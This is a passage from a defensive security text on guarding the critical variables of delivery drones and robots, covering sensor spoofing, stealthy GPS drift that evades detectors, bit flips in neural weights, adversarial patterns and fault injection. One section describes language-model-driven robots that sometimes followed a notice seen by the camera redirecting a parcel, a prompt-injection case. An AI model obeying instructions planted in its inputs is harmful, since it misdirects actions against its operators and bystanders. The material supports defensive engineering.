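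The team chose the candidate variables by hand, from the outputs of modules that are important for steering, braking and acceleration, so neither ranking can include a variable that the team left out. DriveFI can still correct an analyst's opinion of a variable on the list.

### How ARES cuts 64 variables to six

In *Get Your Cyber-Physical Tests Done! Data-Driven Vulnerability Assessment of Robotic Aerial Vehicles*, Ding, Chan and colleagues present ARES, a tool for the ArduPilot drone autopilot that starts with a long list of variables and uses statistics to shorten it. They count more than 2,670 configurable parameters in ArduPilot, and hundreds of parameters and intermediate variables in its main controllers alone. Most run-time monitors watch only a few physical quantities, such as speed and tilt. Ding and colleagues give the example of a scaling factor in PX4's velocity control that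 such monitors leave out. It multiplies a controller's output, although its name does not suggest any danger.

ARES begins with the variables that ArduPilot already records in its flight log, of which there are 342 for its multi-rotor software. For each controller, it takes the relevant logged variables and adds the intermediate values that the controller calculates to produce its output. It finds these values by using program analysis to locate the controller's code in memory, then tracing what that code reads and writes during a flight. This method does not depend on what a value means, so it can include unnamed intermediate results that are hard to find by working back from a description of the harm.

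Ding and colleagues report results for three parts of the software. A PID controller calculates a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. A square-root controller helps control position. The inertial navigation software calculates velocity and position from motion sensor readings.

| Part of the software | Logged variables | Added variables | Total | Selected | Share selected |
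|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controllers | 28 | 36 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Square-root controller | 9 | 12 | 21 | 3 | 14.3% |
| Inertial navigation | 14 | 19 | 33 | 3 | 9.1% |

More than half of the candidates in each row are variables that the flight log would not have supplied.

The data came from five normal simulated flights of about 40 to 70 seconds each. The team recorded every variable 16 times a second, which gave more than 3,000 sets of values. ARES then shortened the list of variables in four steps.

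It first calculates the correlation between every pair of variables. For variables *x* and *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, this is

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²].

A value near 1 means the two rise and fall together, a value near −1 means one rises as the other falls, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Next, hierarchical clustering groups strongly correlated variables together. This speeds up the later steps, and the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance.

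Within each group, ARES fits a regression, an equation that predicts one variable from the others:

roll angle = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + error.

Correlation treats both variables alike, but a regression separates the response, here the roll angle, from the variables that might explain it. A stepwise procedure adds or removes explanatory variables and compares the resulting equations by the Akaike information criterion,

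AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities the equation has to estimate and *L* measures how well it fits the data. The lowest AIC wins. An additional variable has to increase ln *L* by more than 1 to justify its place, which keeps the equation short.

Finally, ARES tests the variables in the winning equation for statistical significance and keeps those with a *p*-value below 0.05. If a variable had no relationship with the roll angle, a result at least this strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For the roll angle, 24 variables remained after those that never changed were removed, and ARES selected four. They include the desired roll angle, which an analyst would expect, and an intermediate value inside the controller, which an analyst could easily overlook.

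A later stage of ARES checks in simulation whether wrong values of the selected variables can make a flight fail. Some could, and existing monitors missed some of these failures, so the statistical steps do find variables that matter. But Ding and colleagues designed this stage to work on the selected variables, so it provides little evidence about the others. The reduction from 64 variables to six therefore doesn't show that the other 58 are harmless.

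### What correlation misses

There are good reasons to doubt that the variables analysts leave out are all harmless. Correlation can make a harmless variable look critical, and it can miss a critical one. If the autopilot copies the roll angle to a display, the copy correlates perfectly with the roll angle, but changing the copy has no effect on the flight. A limit on the drone's tilt may correlate with nothing during gentle flight, yet determine whether the drone crashes in a storm. Regression on data from normal flights has the same weakness, because a good predictor need not be a cause.

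The significance test is also weaker than it looks. It assumes independent observations, but a drone's roll angle at one moment is almost the same as it was a sixteenth of a second earlier. If successive values of both variables have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* readings contain roughly as much information about their relationship as

*n*(1 − *ρ*²) / (1 + *ρ*²)

independent ones. Assuming *ρ* = 0.95, 3,000 readings are worth about 150. With 3,000 independent readings, a correlation as weak as 0.04 would count as significant. With 150, it would have to be about 0.16. ARES may therefore keep some variables on very weak evidence. For a defender this error is tolerable, because it makes the list longer and not shorter.

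Overlapping variables are a greater concern. If two variables carry almost the same information, chance variation in the data may lead the stepwise procedure to drop the one the controller uses and keep the other. Ding and colleagues did not test for this overlap. They also recorded only a few minutes of flight in total, so their analysis would probably miss a variable that matters during a landing in strong wind.

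### Values that stay constant in normal flight

The most important gap concerns variables that never changed in the recordings. If *y* is constant, every *y*ᵢ equals the mean *ȳ*, so the formula for *r* becomes zero divided by zero. ARES removes such variables before the analysis. Ding and colleagues give the three gains of a PID controller as examples, but other researchers already know that these gains are critical, and Petnga and Xu describe an attack that alters them.

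Decision flags have the same problem. If none of the recorded flights includes a delivery, `release_ok` is "no" throughout, and the analysis drops it. The age limit `max_age` does not change during a flight either. These values stay constant because legitimate code has no reason to change them, so the recordings don't show what would happen if somebody else did.

When Jha and colleagues collected training data for DriveFI, some variables took all their possible values in normal driving. Others "simply do not vary naturally", so the team injected faults to make them vary. A defender can do the same with flags and settings that don't vary in normal operation.

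A team may even be able to skip the statistical selection for a list as short as 64 variables. Suppose it tries four wrong values of each variable at ten moments, and each simulation takes one minute. The 2,560 runs would take about 43 hours on one computer. Testing all 2,670 parameters this way would take about 74 days on one computer, or a day and a half on 50. On these assumptions, statistics such as those in ARES are more useful for deciding what to test first than what to leave out.

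Flags also have to be tested in the right context. In the five-line program that sets `release_ok`, changing `authorised` from "no" to "yes" makes no difference while the drone is in transit, because `at_place` is still "no". When four conditions must all be "yes", changing one affects the result only if the other three are already "yes", which is true in one of their eight combinations. With ten conditions, it is true in one of 512, so a team that chose contexts at random would usually conclude that the flag was harmless. The team can avoid this by using the context table from the hazard analysis, which shows which combination permits the action. They can set up that combination, make one condition false, and then change its flag to "yes" anyway.

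Backups cause a similar problem. If the winch needs an "area clear" label from both an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, changing either label alone will not lower a parcel onto anyone. An experiment that changes one variable at a time will therefore make both labels look harmless, even though changing them together would be dangerous. Sixty-four variables form 2,016 pairs. Testing every pair, with four wrong values for each variable and at ten moments, would take about 224 days on one computer, or four and a half days on 50. Testing all larger combinations quickly becomes impractical, so the team has to use a fault tree or the dependence graph to choose which to test.

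### Settings by the million

The weights of a neural network also stay constant in flight. A weight is a stored number that determines how strongly one value inside the network affects another. The model that produces the "area clear" label may have millions of weights, and an analysis based on natural variation would discard them all.

Research on image classifiers has shown that changing a handful of well-chosen bits, among many millions, can reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, while changing the same number of random bits usually has little effect. This is partly because some bits affect a stored number far more than others. In a typical 8-bit weight, which ranges from −128 to 127, flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by 1, while flipping the highest bit changes it by 128. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping a single bit can turn 0.5 into about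 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to overwhelm everything else the network calculates.

The results from self-driving cars are more reassuring, but they concern temporary faults. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which as many as 20% of faults silently corrupted the output of perception networks tested in isolation. In complete driving systems, faults in the graphics processor rarely led to a misclassified object, and none of the misclassifications changed the car's commands. These faults struck during a calculation, and their effects lasted for at most eight consecutive images. The team did not test altered stored weights because it assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory. An altered weight would affect every image until the software reloaded the model, so the car would have no unaffected images to correct the mistake.

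Testing weights one bit at a time is impossible in practice. A model with ten million 8-bit weights has 80 million bits, and at one minute per simulation the experiment would take about 152 years. Instead, engineers can estimate the sensitivity of every weight from the network's gradients. If *E* is the model's error on a set of test images, a small change Δ*w* in a weight changes it by approximately

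Δ*E* ≈ (∂*E*/∂*w*) Δ*w*.

The method that trains neural networks already calculates ∂*E*/∂*w* for all the weights together, so this ranking takes little extra work. The ranking is less reliable for large changes, such as a change in a high bit. It also depends on the test images. A weight that matters only for recognising a child in a dark coat will get a low score if no such child appears in them. Engineers therefore need to check the top-ranked weights by changing them, preferably using images of situations close to the harm they want to prevent.

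Such a ranking lets designers protect only the most critical bits. Protecting the highest bit of every 8-bit weight covers one eighth of the storage and prevents the largest single-bit changes. This makes an attack harder but still possible, because the next bit can change a weight by 64, and an attacker who knows which bits are protected can search the rest for the most damaging ones. Error-correcting memory also offers limited protection against attacks, because the usual codes correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two, which suits random faults better than deliberate changes.

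Unlike most state variables, weights should not change in flight. The defender can therefore store the whole model in read-only memory, or check it with a cryptographic hash, a short value that would almost certainly differ if any bit of the model had changed. The model can then be a single entry on the list of critical variables, and nobody has to decide which weights matter. But a full check may be too slow. If the drone's computer can check 200 megabytes a second, a ten-megabyte model takes 50 milliseconds, and the winch code can act on a false label within five. Checking only the most sensitive 1% of the weights would take half a millisecond, so the software could do that before every use of the label and check the rest in the background. The label can still be wrong even if a complete check finds that the weights are unchanged.

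## When is a variable false although nobody altered it in memory?

Suppose a false satellite signal gives the delivery drone a position fix over 12 Mill Lane when it is over number 16. The estimator combines this fix with its other readings, and legitimate code writes the result to `position`. The value matches its protected copy, the operator's signature verifies, and the place test on the authorisation passes, so the winch lowers the parcel into the wrong garden.

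An attacker who can influence what a sensor or classifier takes in can make a variable false without touching memory. This is the most serious objection to guarding only a few variables. *VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that encryption, network protection and software defences do not stop such attacks. The guards still work as designed, but most of them check whether a variable has been altered, and the drone also needs it to be accurate.

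| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a message | The holder of the key sent exactly this message | The sender's own information |
| Comparison with a protected copy | Legitimate code wrote this value last | The inputs to that code |
| Hash of a model's weights | The model is the one the designers installed | The model's label for this image |
| Comparison with a physical prediction | The value is plausible, given the drone's recent motion | An error too small or too slow to stand out |

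Only the physical prediction provides evidence of accuracy.

### Predict, compare, accumulate

A physical-consistency monitor predicts each sensor reading from the drone's last known state and its motor commands. It then subtracts the prediction *ŷ* from the actual reading *y* to get a residual, *r*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*). Sensors are noisy, so one large residual means little. Many monitors therefore keep a running total, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

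*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + |*r*(*t*)| − *b*).

The allowance *b* is slightly larger than the average residual in normal flight, so the total *S* usually falls back to zero. The monitor raises an alarm if *S* exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose a monitor checks the drone's speed reading five times a second. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, so |*r*| averages 0.40 even when nothing is wrong. The designers set *b* to 0.6 and the threshold to 2.5. If the drone navigates by this speed reading, a persistent error also makes its position wrong:

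| Error in the speed reading (m/s) | Average size of residual (m/s) | Alarm | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Very rarely | None |
| 5 | 5.0 | At the first reading | 1 m at the alarm |
| 1 | 1.0 | After about 1.4 seconds | 1.4 m at the alarm |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | Usually none within a minute | 15 m after a minute |

The smallest error does the most damage. It raises the average residual by only 0.05, which leaves that average below the allowance *b*. Reducing *b* to 0.4 would reveal the error, but noise alone would then push the total over the threshold on ordinary flights. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in drone detectors. They respond well to a sudden jump but don't raise an alarm during a slow drift until the accumulated error is large.

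Part of the difficulty comes from taking the absolute value, which prevents positive and negative noise from cancelling. A moving average keeps the sign:

*M*(*t*) = *λr*(*t*) + (1 − *λ*)*M*(*t* − 1).

With *λ* = 0.02, the noise in *M* has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a persistent error of 0.25 stands out. If the monitor raises an alarm when *M* rises above 0.2 or falls below −0.2, it will detect this error after about 16 seconds, when the position is wrong by 4 metres. A smaller *λ* would filter out more noise but delay the alarm.

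This calculation assumes that the false readings do not affect the predictions. If the estimator gradually incorporates them, the predictions move towards the false values and the residual shrinks.

### Detection and recovery on a flying drone

VIMU, a system for the PX4 autopilot, combines a running total with a moving average. It limits how much any one residual can contribute to the average, so small persistent errors count for more. Its predictions come from a detailed model of the aircraft that includes air resistance, battery voltage and the time the rotors take to change speed. To keep false readings out of its estimate, VIMU holds each measurement from the inertial sensors for half a second before using it. If it raises an alarm in that time, it discards the stored measurements. If all the inertial sensors give false readings, the flight controller uses the model's predictions instead.

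Wang and colleagues recorded 50 flights for each type of attack and compared VIMU with three earlier systems. They counted a recovery as effective while the drone's estimated position stayed within three metres of its true position. When all the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, gave false readings in simulation, an earlier recovery system remained effective for less than three seconds, compared with more than 300 seconds for VIMU in many flights.

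A real quadcopter held its attitude for about 26 seconds with false readings from all three gyroscopes. With recovery switched off, it crashed at once. VIMU's detector raised the alarm in about 20 milliseconds, while CUSUM alone raised none within a second. However, the team injected the false readings in software instead of interfering with the physical sensors, and assumed that the motors worked and that the drone had an accurate estimate of its initial state. The gap between 26 seconds and the 300 achieved in simulation also suggests that simulation overstates how well the method works. A drone hovering at 25 feet could land in 26 seconds, but one descending from 60 metres at two metres per second would need 30 seconds.

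The monitor also has to run within the capacity of the autopilot's processor. VIMU raised average processor use from about 51% to 68%, which leaves less time for the memory checks that protect integrity.

VIMU took longer to detect false satellite signals, raising an alarm after seven to nine seconds when the signals affected both position and velocity. A drone drifting at two metres per second would move 14 to 18 metres in that time, far enough to reach a neighbour's garden. The delivery drone could reduce this risk by hovering for ten seconds before it lowers the parcel, which would give VIMU time to raise an alarm.

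Also, a delivery drone's mass changes when it picks up or releases a parcel, unlike a survey drone's. The quadcopter in the real flights weighed 2.64 kilograms, so a one-kilogram parcel would increase its mass by 38%. The model's predictions would be wrong unless the software updated the stored mass each time. The stored mass is therefore a critical variable. The monitor's allowance and thresholds are critical too, since an intruder could silence the alarm by raising a threshold.

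Another approach is to train a controller to fly acceptably despite false readings. *ARMOR* reports success rates of 87% with false satellite readings, 83% with false gyroscope readings and 94% with false magnetometer readings, with no crashes in these tests. An existing learned controller achieved 82%, 78% and 92%, so the improvement was small. ARMOR's controller also did better than the methods it was compared with when the error grew gradually. But a drone can fly steadily with the parcel above the wrong garden, so the winch would still need separate evidence of position.

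### When no detector can reveal the error

Better detectors force an attacker to be more patient, but Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024), in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, show that patience can be enough. They call an attack *ε*-stealthy if no detector can achieve

*P*(alarm | attack) − *P*(alarm | no attack) > *ε*.

When *ε* is close to zero, even the best possible detector does hardly better than chance. False satellite readings alone can provably cause an arbitrarily large position error and remain stealthy in this sense if the drone and its controller are incrementally exponentially stable, meaning that when two copies of the system start in different states but receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. Engineers usually want this property because it makes a drone recover from disturbances.

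In simulation, the drone ended its route ten metres from the intended point. Over 5,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms at almost the same rate with and without the attack. A stealthier attack takes longer to produce the same error, so an attacker has less opportunity during a ten-minute delivery than during a two-hour survey flight.

The proof covers every detector that uses only the drone's satellite and inertial readings, but not one that has other evidence, such as camera images of the ground matched to a stored map. The inertial sensors in the model measure the drone's orientation and rotation, so they cannot directly reveal a false position. A second source of position is more useful against this kind of attack than a more sophisticated calculation with the same data.

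A sensor can also give false readings if somebody changes its settings. Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) found in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* that reconfigured sensors could supply outdated data, or none, while the flight controller's code ran normally. Drones crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from their planned paths, and existing detectors did not recognise the attacks. The changed settings persisted after the attacker was out of range.

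These settings are stored in the sensor, so a search of the flight computer's memory would not find them. A defender should add them to the list of critical variables, along with the age of each reading. The software could check the settings periodically during flight, but this helps only if the connection to the sensor is trustworthy.

### How many false sensors can a drone tolerate?

Suppose that *p* sensors measure the same quantity without noise and an attacker controls *q* of them. Software can always recover the true value only if the sound sensors are in the majority:

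*p* ≥ 2*q* + 1.

Software can detect that a sensor reading is false if at least one other sensor is accurate, because the two readings will differ. But it may not be able to determine which reading to reject. If two altimeters read 20 metres and two read 30, for example, the readings alone don't show which pair is correct.

Control theorists have extended this result to sensors that measure different things. A state is observable from a group of sensors if their readings over time, together with the known commands, determine it uniquely. Without noise, software can recover the state despite false readings from any *q* sensors if and only if the state remains observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed.

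To see why, suppose that without some group of 2*q* sensors, the remaining readings fit two possible states. The attacker can make *q* sensors in that group give readings that fit the wrong state, while the other *q* give correct ones. The software then has equally good evidence for both states. This cannot happen if the condition holds, because the true state agrees with at least *p* − *q* sensors. Any other state that agreed with as many would have to match at least *p* − 2*q* sound sensors, whose readings fit only the true state.

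Under this limit, the delivery drone cannot tolerate one false sensor if its satellite receiver is its only source of horizontal position. To tolerate one, it would need three sources, such as a satellite receiver, a camera with a stored map, and a radio beacon at the delivery point. Three satellite receivers would not be enough, because the same false signal could affect all of them. Because real sensors are noisy, the software can recover the position only approximately. If it takes the middle of three readings and only one is false, the result will lie between the two sound readings.

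Some experiments seem to beat this limit. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a small wheeled robot that could identify which of its three sensors were giving false readings even when only one was correct. A majority vote would have rejected the correct one. Across 20 experiments, the average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1%, and the average delay was at most 0.40 seconds.

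The robot had extra evidence because its software predicted each new state from the previous one and a trusted record of the commands. Guo and colleagues tested specific attacks on a robot that began with a reliable estimate of its state, whereas the mathematical limit assumes that the initial state is unknown and that the attacker can do anything with the sensors they control. Predictions like the robot's become less certain over time, and an attacker who changes the readings slowly may be able to influence them.

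They also thought it would be very difficult for an attacker to falsify all the sensors at once. Seven years later, *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) allowed for attacks on any combination of sensors, including all of them. It cites earlier work in which a single attacker affected a drone's gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer together. Sensors of different types are therefore not necessarily independent.

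If only some sensors give false readings, it helps to know which ones. Dash and colleagues tested an existing recovery method that disconnects every sensor after an alarm. With two of five sensors giving false readings, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its destination. Their system, DeLorean, traces the errors to particular sensors and continues to use the others. It identified attacked sensors with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5%, and recovery succeeded in 93% of cases across four real and two simulated vehicles.

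DeLorean also completed every mission in its tests with stealthy attacks. But it depends on a detector eventually raising an alarm, so this result does not extend to the undetectable errors that Khazraei and colleagues describe. It reconstructs the missing values from a stored history that must predate the attack, so that history also needs protection, and the drone must take off where its sensors are reliable.

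### Patterns that mislead a camera

Software can mislabel an accurate camera image. A classifier calculates its score for "person" from all the pixels, and each pixel has a gradient, just as each weight does, so small changes to the pixels can all push the score the same way. Thousands of changes too small to notice can together reverse the label. A printed pattern covers only part of the scene but can change those pixels much more. Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown that physical patterns can make software miss a person or misread a road sign. For the delivery drone, the dangerous result is a missed person. Checking several images in a row gives little protection, because a printed pattern can stay in view and cause the same error in each one.

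Tracking software has a related weakness because it predicts where an object will appear next and matches that prediction to a nearby detection. A pattern that hides the approved cart breaks the tracking, which should cancel the authorisation. But a pattern might instead shift the estimated position gradually without breaking the tracking, and checking the code printed on the cart would then be more reliable.

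One defence is to include misleading images in the classifier's training data. This mainly helps against patterns similar to the ones in training, and can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Another, randomised smoothing, provides a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and selects the most common label. If a proportion *p* of all possible noisy copies would receive that label, no change smaller than

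*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

This guarantee is too small to cover most printed patterns. With pixel values from 0 to 1, *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, a pattern that changes 1% of the values by 0.5 each has a size of about 19, almost 17 times *R*. The method also has to classify many copies of each image, which is difficult at 30 images a second.

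Masking is better suited to small patterns. The software makes several copies of the image, covers a different part of each, and classifies them all. If the masks are large enough and overlap, at least one will hide the whole pattern. For the delivery drone, the safe rule is to report "area clear" only if the classifier finds no person in any copy. This increases false alarms. If the classifier wrongly detects a person in 0.1% of masked images of an empty garden, and these errors are independent, a drone using 36 masks would refuse about 3.5% of deliveries to empty gardens. The rule can also fail if the pattern is on a person's clothes, because the mask that hides the pattern may hide most of the person too.

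A thermal camera provides a different kind of evidence, because a pattern that affects an ordinary image may have little effect on a heat image. This holds only if the two cameras are not aimed using the same height estimate.

### When the target exists only as text

Some robots take their plans from a large language model. Others use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In either case, the target and the permission to act may exist only as words in the model's context (its input text and images), such as "Deliver to 12 Mill Lane, but lower the parcel only if the garden is empty."

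A memory check then has no variable called `destination` to protect, and program analysis has no obvious place to start. The designers could hash the context to detect altered words, but the hash would not show which words determine the model's next action.

Suppose the camera picks up a notice telling couriers to leave parcels for number 12 at number 14. The text in the context has integrity, because legitimate code put it there, and it accurately records the notice. Yet the drone may deliver to the wrong house if the model follows the notice, as the language models in Chepuri and Srivastava's trials sometimes did. A condition can also disappear without an attack, for example if the software shortens a long context and drops "only if the garden is empty".

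Designers have to make these values explicit before they can guard them. They can turn the operator's sentence into the fields of a signed mission kept outside the model, so that a gate such as AuthGuard-R can check each requested action against those fields. If another language model extracts the fields, the operator should confirm them before signing, because the extraction could also be wrong.

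The comparison checks the destination but not whether the garden is empty. If the model reports that nobody is there, the gate needs evidence from another source before accepting that report.

A vision-language-action model may produce only motor commands, without a request that another program could inspect. A separate program can still limit what those commands do, for example by keeping the winch locked unless the drone is within five metres of the approved place. This would prevent delivery to a house farther away, but not to the wrong part of the same garden. A tighter limit requires a more accurate position estimate.

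### Adding independent evidence to the set

To stop a route that begins with a false reading or a misleading scene, the defender has to protect the stored value together with evidence from a source that the same attack would not affect. That evidence usually depends on further stored values:

| Value | Independent evidence | Further values to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate | Match between a camera image and a stored map, or a beacon at the delivery point | Map, beacon's key, limit on disagreement |
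| Speed and tilt | Prediction from the motor commands | Mass, model settings, alarm thresholds |
| "Area clear" label | Thermal camera with its own search area | Time of each image, alignment of the cameras |
| Destination in a model's context | Signed mission record outside the model | Mission fields, operator's public key |

A covering set therefore has to treat some protections as a group, because they work only together. Adding the map match stops an attack that uses false satellite signals only if the software also protects the map and the winch code responds when the map and satellite positions disagree.

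Requiring independent evidence also leads to more refusals. If the ordinary and thermal cameras each wrongly report a person in 1% of empty gardens, and their errors are independent, requiring both to report "clear" will block almost twice as many safe deliveries as relying on one camera.

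## Which attack routes are realistic for drones, robots and vehicles?

A covering set stops only the attack routes that defenders have listed. If the delivery drone's list omits a stolen operator password, a thief with the password may still be able to direct the drone, even when the set covers every entry. But listing every attack that anyone has imagined may make the set too large to protect. Defenders can start from published catalogues of threats and then judge which entries a realistic attacker could use against their own machine.

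### What makes an attack realistic?

An attack is realistic if somebody with a motive could get the access, skill, money and opportunity it requires. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, allows a similar approach, in which analysts rate the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and opportunity an attack needs.

A demonstration outside the laboratory shows that an attack can work, but not that anyone has a reason to use it. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because companies often keep incidents private and investigators may never recover the machine.

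Cost depends on how many machines an attacker can reach with the same work. If preparing an attack costs *F* and using it costs *c* per machine, the average cost for *n* machines is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

Suppose that extracting the secret key for a drone's radio link costs £20,000, and that each forged command afterwards costs £5. Attacking one drone then costs £20,005, which makes no sense for stealing a parcel, especially since an attacker who can open the drone to extract the key can already take the parcel. But if 2,000 drones share the key, the average cost per drone falls to £15. Giving each drone its own key removes that saving, even if each key is no harder to extract.

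Ratings of the skill an attack requires also go out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces that a new release of ATT&CK, the US research non-profit's catalogue of attacker behaviour, adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. One incident doesn't show how much AI lowers the skill required, but analysts should recheck any rating that assumes an attacker needs years of training.

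### What the catalogues contain

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers road vehicles from motorcycles to lorries. Approval authorities must reject a vehicle type if its manufacturer has not considered all the threats in Annex 5. The annex lists 30 threats (numbered up to 32, skipping 14 and 30) in seven groups, with 69 examples. Huq, Vosseler and Baba get the same totals in *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*, a report from the security company Trend Micro.

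MITRE's EMB3D is a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, the small computers inside products such as cars, medical equipment and industrial machines. A user selects a device's properties, and the catalogue returns the threats that those properties make possible. MITRE's *Version History* records that the June 2026 release did not change the threats, so the threat content dates from April 2025.

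ATT&CK has a separate part for industrial control systems, which run plants such as power stations and waterworks. In the October 2026 release, that part lists 12 tactics (an attacker's goals), 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques (ways of achieving those goals), 18 asset types and 10 campaigns.

Much of the detail about drones comes from academic surveys. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 547 articles selected from more than 25,000. It describes attacks under 35 headings and scores them for each phase of a flight, from planning to emergencies.

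| Catalogue | Version | Size | Main gap for an autonomous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, Annex 5 | Supplement 3, January 2025 | 30 threats, 69 examples | Names no attacks on machine learning |
| EMB3D | 2.0.2, June 2026 | Varies with the device | Describes effects on the device, not on people near it |
| ATT&CK for industrial control systems | 20, October 2026 | 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques | Written for industrial plants |
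| Shrestha and colleagues' survey | 2025 | 35 headings | Scores rest on personal judgement |

A longer catalogue is not necessarily more complete, because entries vary widely in breadth. Annex 5 lists all software bugs as one example, but lists abuse of privileges by staff twice, as a way to attack a vehicle and as a way to steal data.

The catalogues are also based on different kinds of evidence. ATT&CK relies mainly on what attackers have done. MITRE's *EMB3D™ Background* explains that EMB3D includes threats seen in the field, proofs of concept and theoretical research. A defender who merges the two lists should record the evidence for each entry, or a theoretical attack will look as well established as one that attackers have used.

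Some of the countermeasures in Annex 5 do not fit the threats. The annex requires vehicles to verify that satellite navigation messages are authentic and unaltered. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, as Shrestha and colleagues point out, and ordinary receivers have little way to verify who sent them. The annex also requires measures against unauthorised access to counter a magnet that distorts a gearbox sensor, but these would not reveal the false reading. It does suggest comparing data from different sources, but only as a countermeasure to attempts to evade monitoring systems.

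Annex 5 names few stored values, among them brake settings, the threshold for deploying an airbag, and recorded speed and direction. It lists no machine-learning attacks, but manufacturers must still consider "any other relevant risk", so the omission does not excuse them from protecting a classifier. The annex may also change, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) lists a UK proposal from April 2026 to amend the annex's tables, under the title "operator risks".

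### Seven ways in

A defender can identify attack routes by connecting each catalogue entry to the variables an attacker could change. Sorting the entries by where the attacker gains access makes this easier, because the point of access largely determines those variables.

| Entry point | Access needed | Critical variables within reach on the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Radio commands | Radio range, or the network that carries the link | Mode, destination, next waypoint |
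| Mission and configuration uploads | Planning database, operator's account or maintenance port | Destination, flight boundary, controller gains, `max_age` |
| Sensors | A position near the drone or in the camera's view | Position estimate, height, "area clear" label |
| Software flaws | Any input that the faulty code accepts | Values that the faulty code can write to, possibly `release_ok` |
| Hardware | Usually the drone itself | Stored keys, sensor settings, the result of a check |
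| Supply chain | A supplier, a software project or the update server | Potentially everything, including the guards |
| Operators and ground stations | A deceived employee, an infected computer or an insider | Anything the operator may set or sign |

Radio attacks have worked on real equipment. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 thesis in which Marty tested MAVLink, a widely used protocol for drone commands. Marty found that an outsider could inject messages and hijack a drone in flight because nothing verified the sender. A newer version of the protocol supports optional signatures, but operators often leave them off. The setting that requires signatures is therefore also a critical variable.

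Configuration attacks often come from owners. Since at least 2017, some owners of DJI drones have altered the software or settings to remove height limits and no-fly zones. A third party could make similar changes through the planning system. Shrestha and colleagues warn that drone operators often keep flight paths and no-fly zones in databases, and that an intruder who alters the records could redirect an aircraft or switch off a no-fly zone. The drone would receive the false boundary from its usual source, so a guard on the drone's memory would not detect it.

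The best-known sensor case is Iran's capture of a US RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, but its cause is still disputed. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the attacker jammed the drone's satellite navigation and supplied false positions to make it land. An Iranian engineer gave the press a similar account, but US officials blamed a malfunction. The experiments on satellite deception are better evidence that this route is possible, although they don't show how often attackers use it.

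Software flaws let attackers reach the most machines with the least physical access. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep Cherokee's internet-connected entertainment system to remotely control some of the car's functions, including its transmission and brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up software of several four-legged and humanoid Unitree robots. The flaw gave an attacker within radio range full control of the robot's computer, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

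Drone autopilots have many flaws that attackers could look for. Konapalli and colleagues report that regular scans of ArduPilot found 889 defects over four years, 431 of which were still unresolved when the scans ended in 2019. Not every defect is exploitable, and the figures are too old to describe the current software, but they suggest that a defender should assume some flaws remain.

Hardware attacks range from crude to highly technical. Some lorry drivers have used magnets to falsify the recorded driving time that regulators use to enforce rest breaks. Physical fault injection is more technical. An attacker briefly disturbs a processor's power supply or exposes the chip to an electromagnetic pulse, which may make the processor skip an instruction or store a wrong bit. In 2023, researchers in Berlin used a voltage fault to run their own software on a Tesla's entertainment computer.

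A fault of this kind can defeat a guard without changing the variable it protects. Suppose the winch code compares `release_ok` with its protected copy and stops if they differ. If the fault makes the processor skip the comparison, a correct copy has no effect. Repeating the comparison helps because the attacker then needs two well-timed faults, but it takes more processor time. The attacker usually needs physical access to the machine and specialist equipment, so this route is more realistic for a stolen drone or a vehicle in a workshop than for a drone in flight. It may be most useful to an attacker for preparing attacks on other machines.

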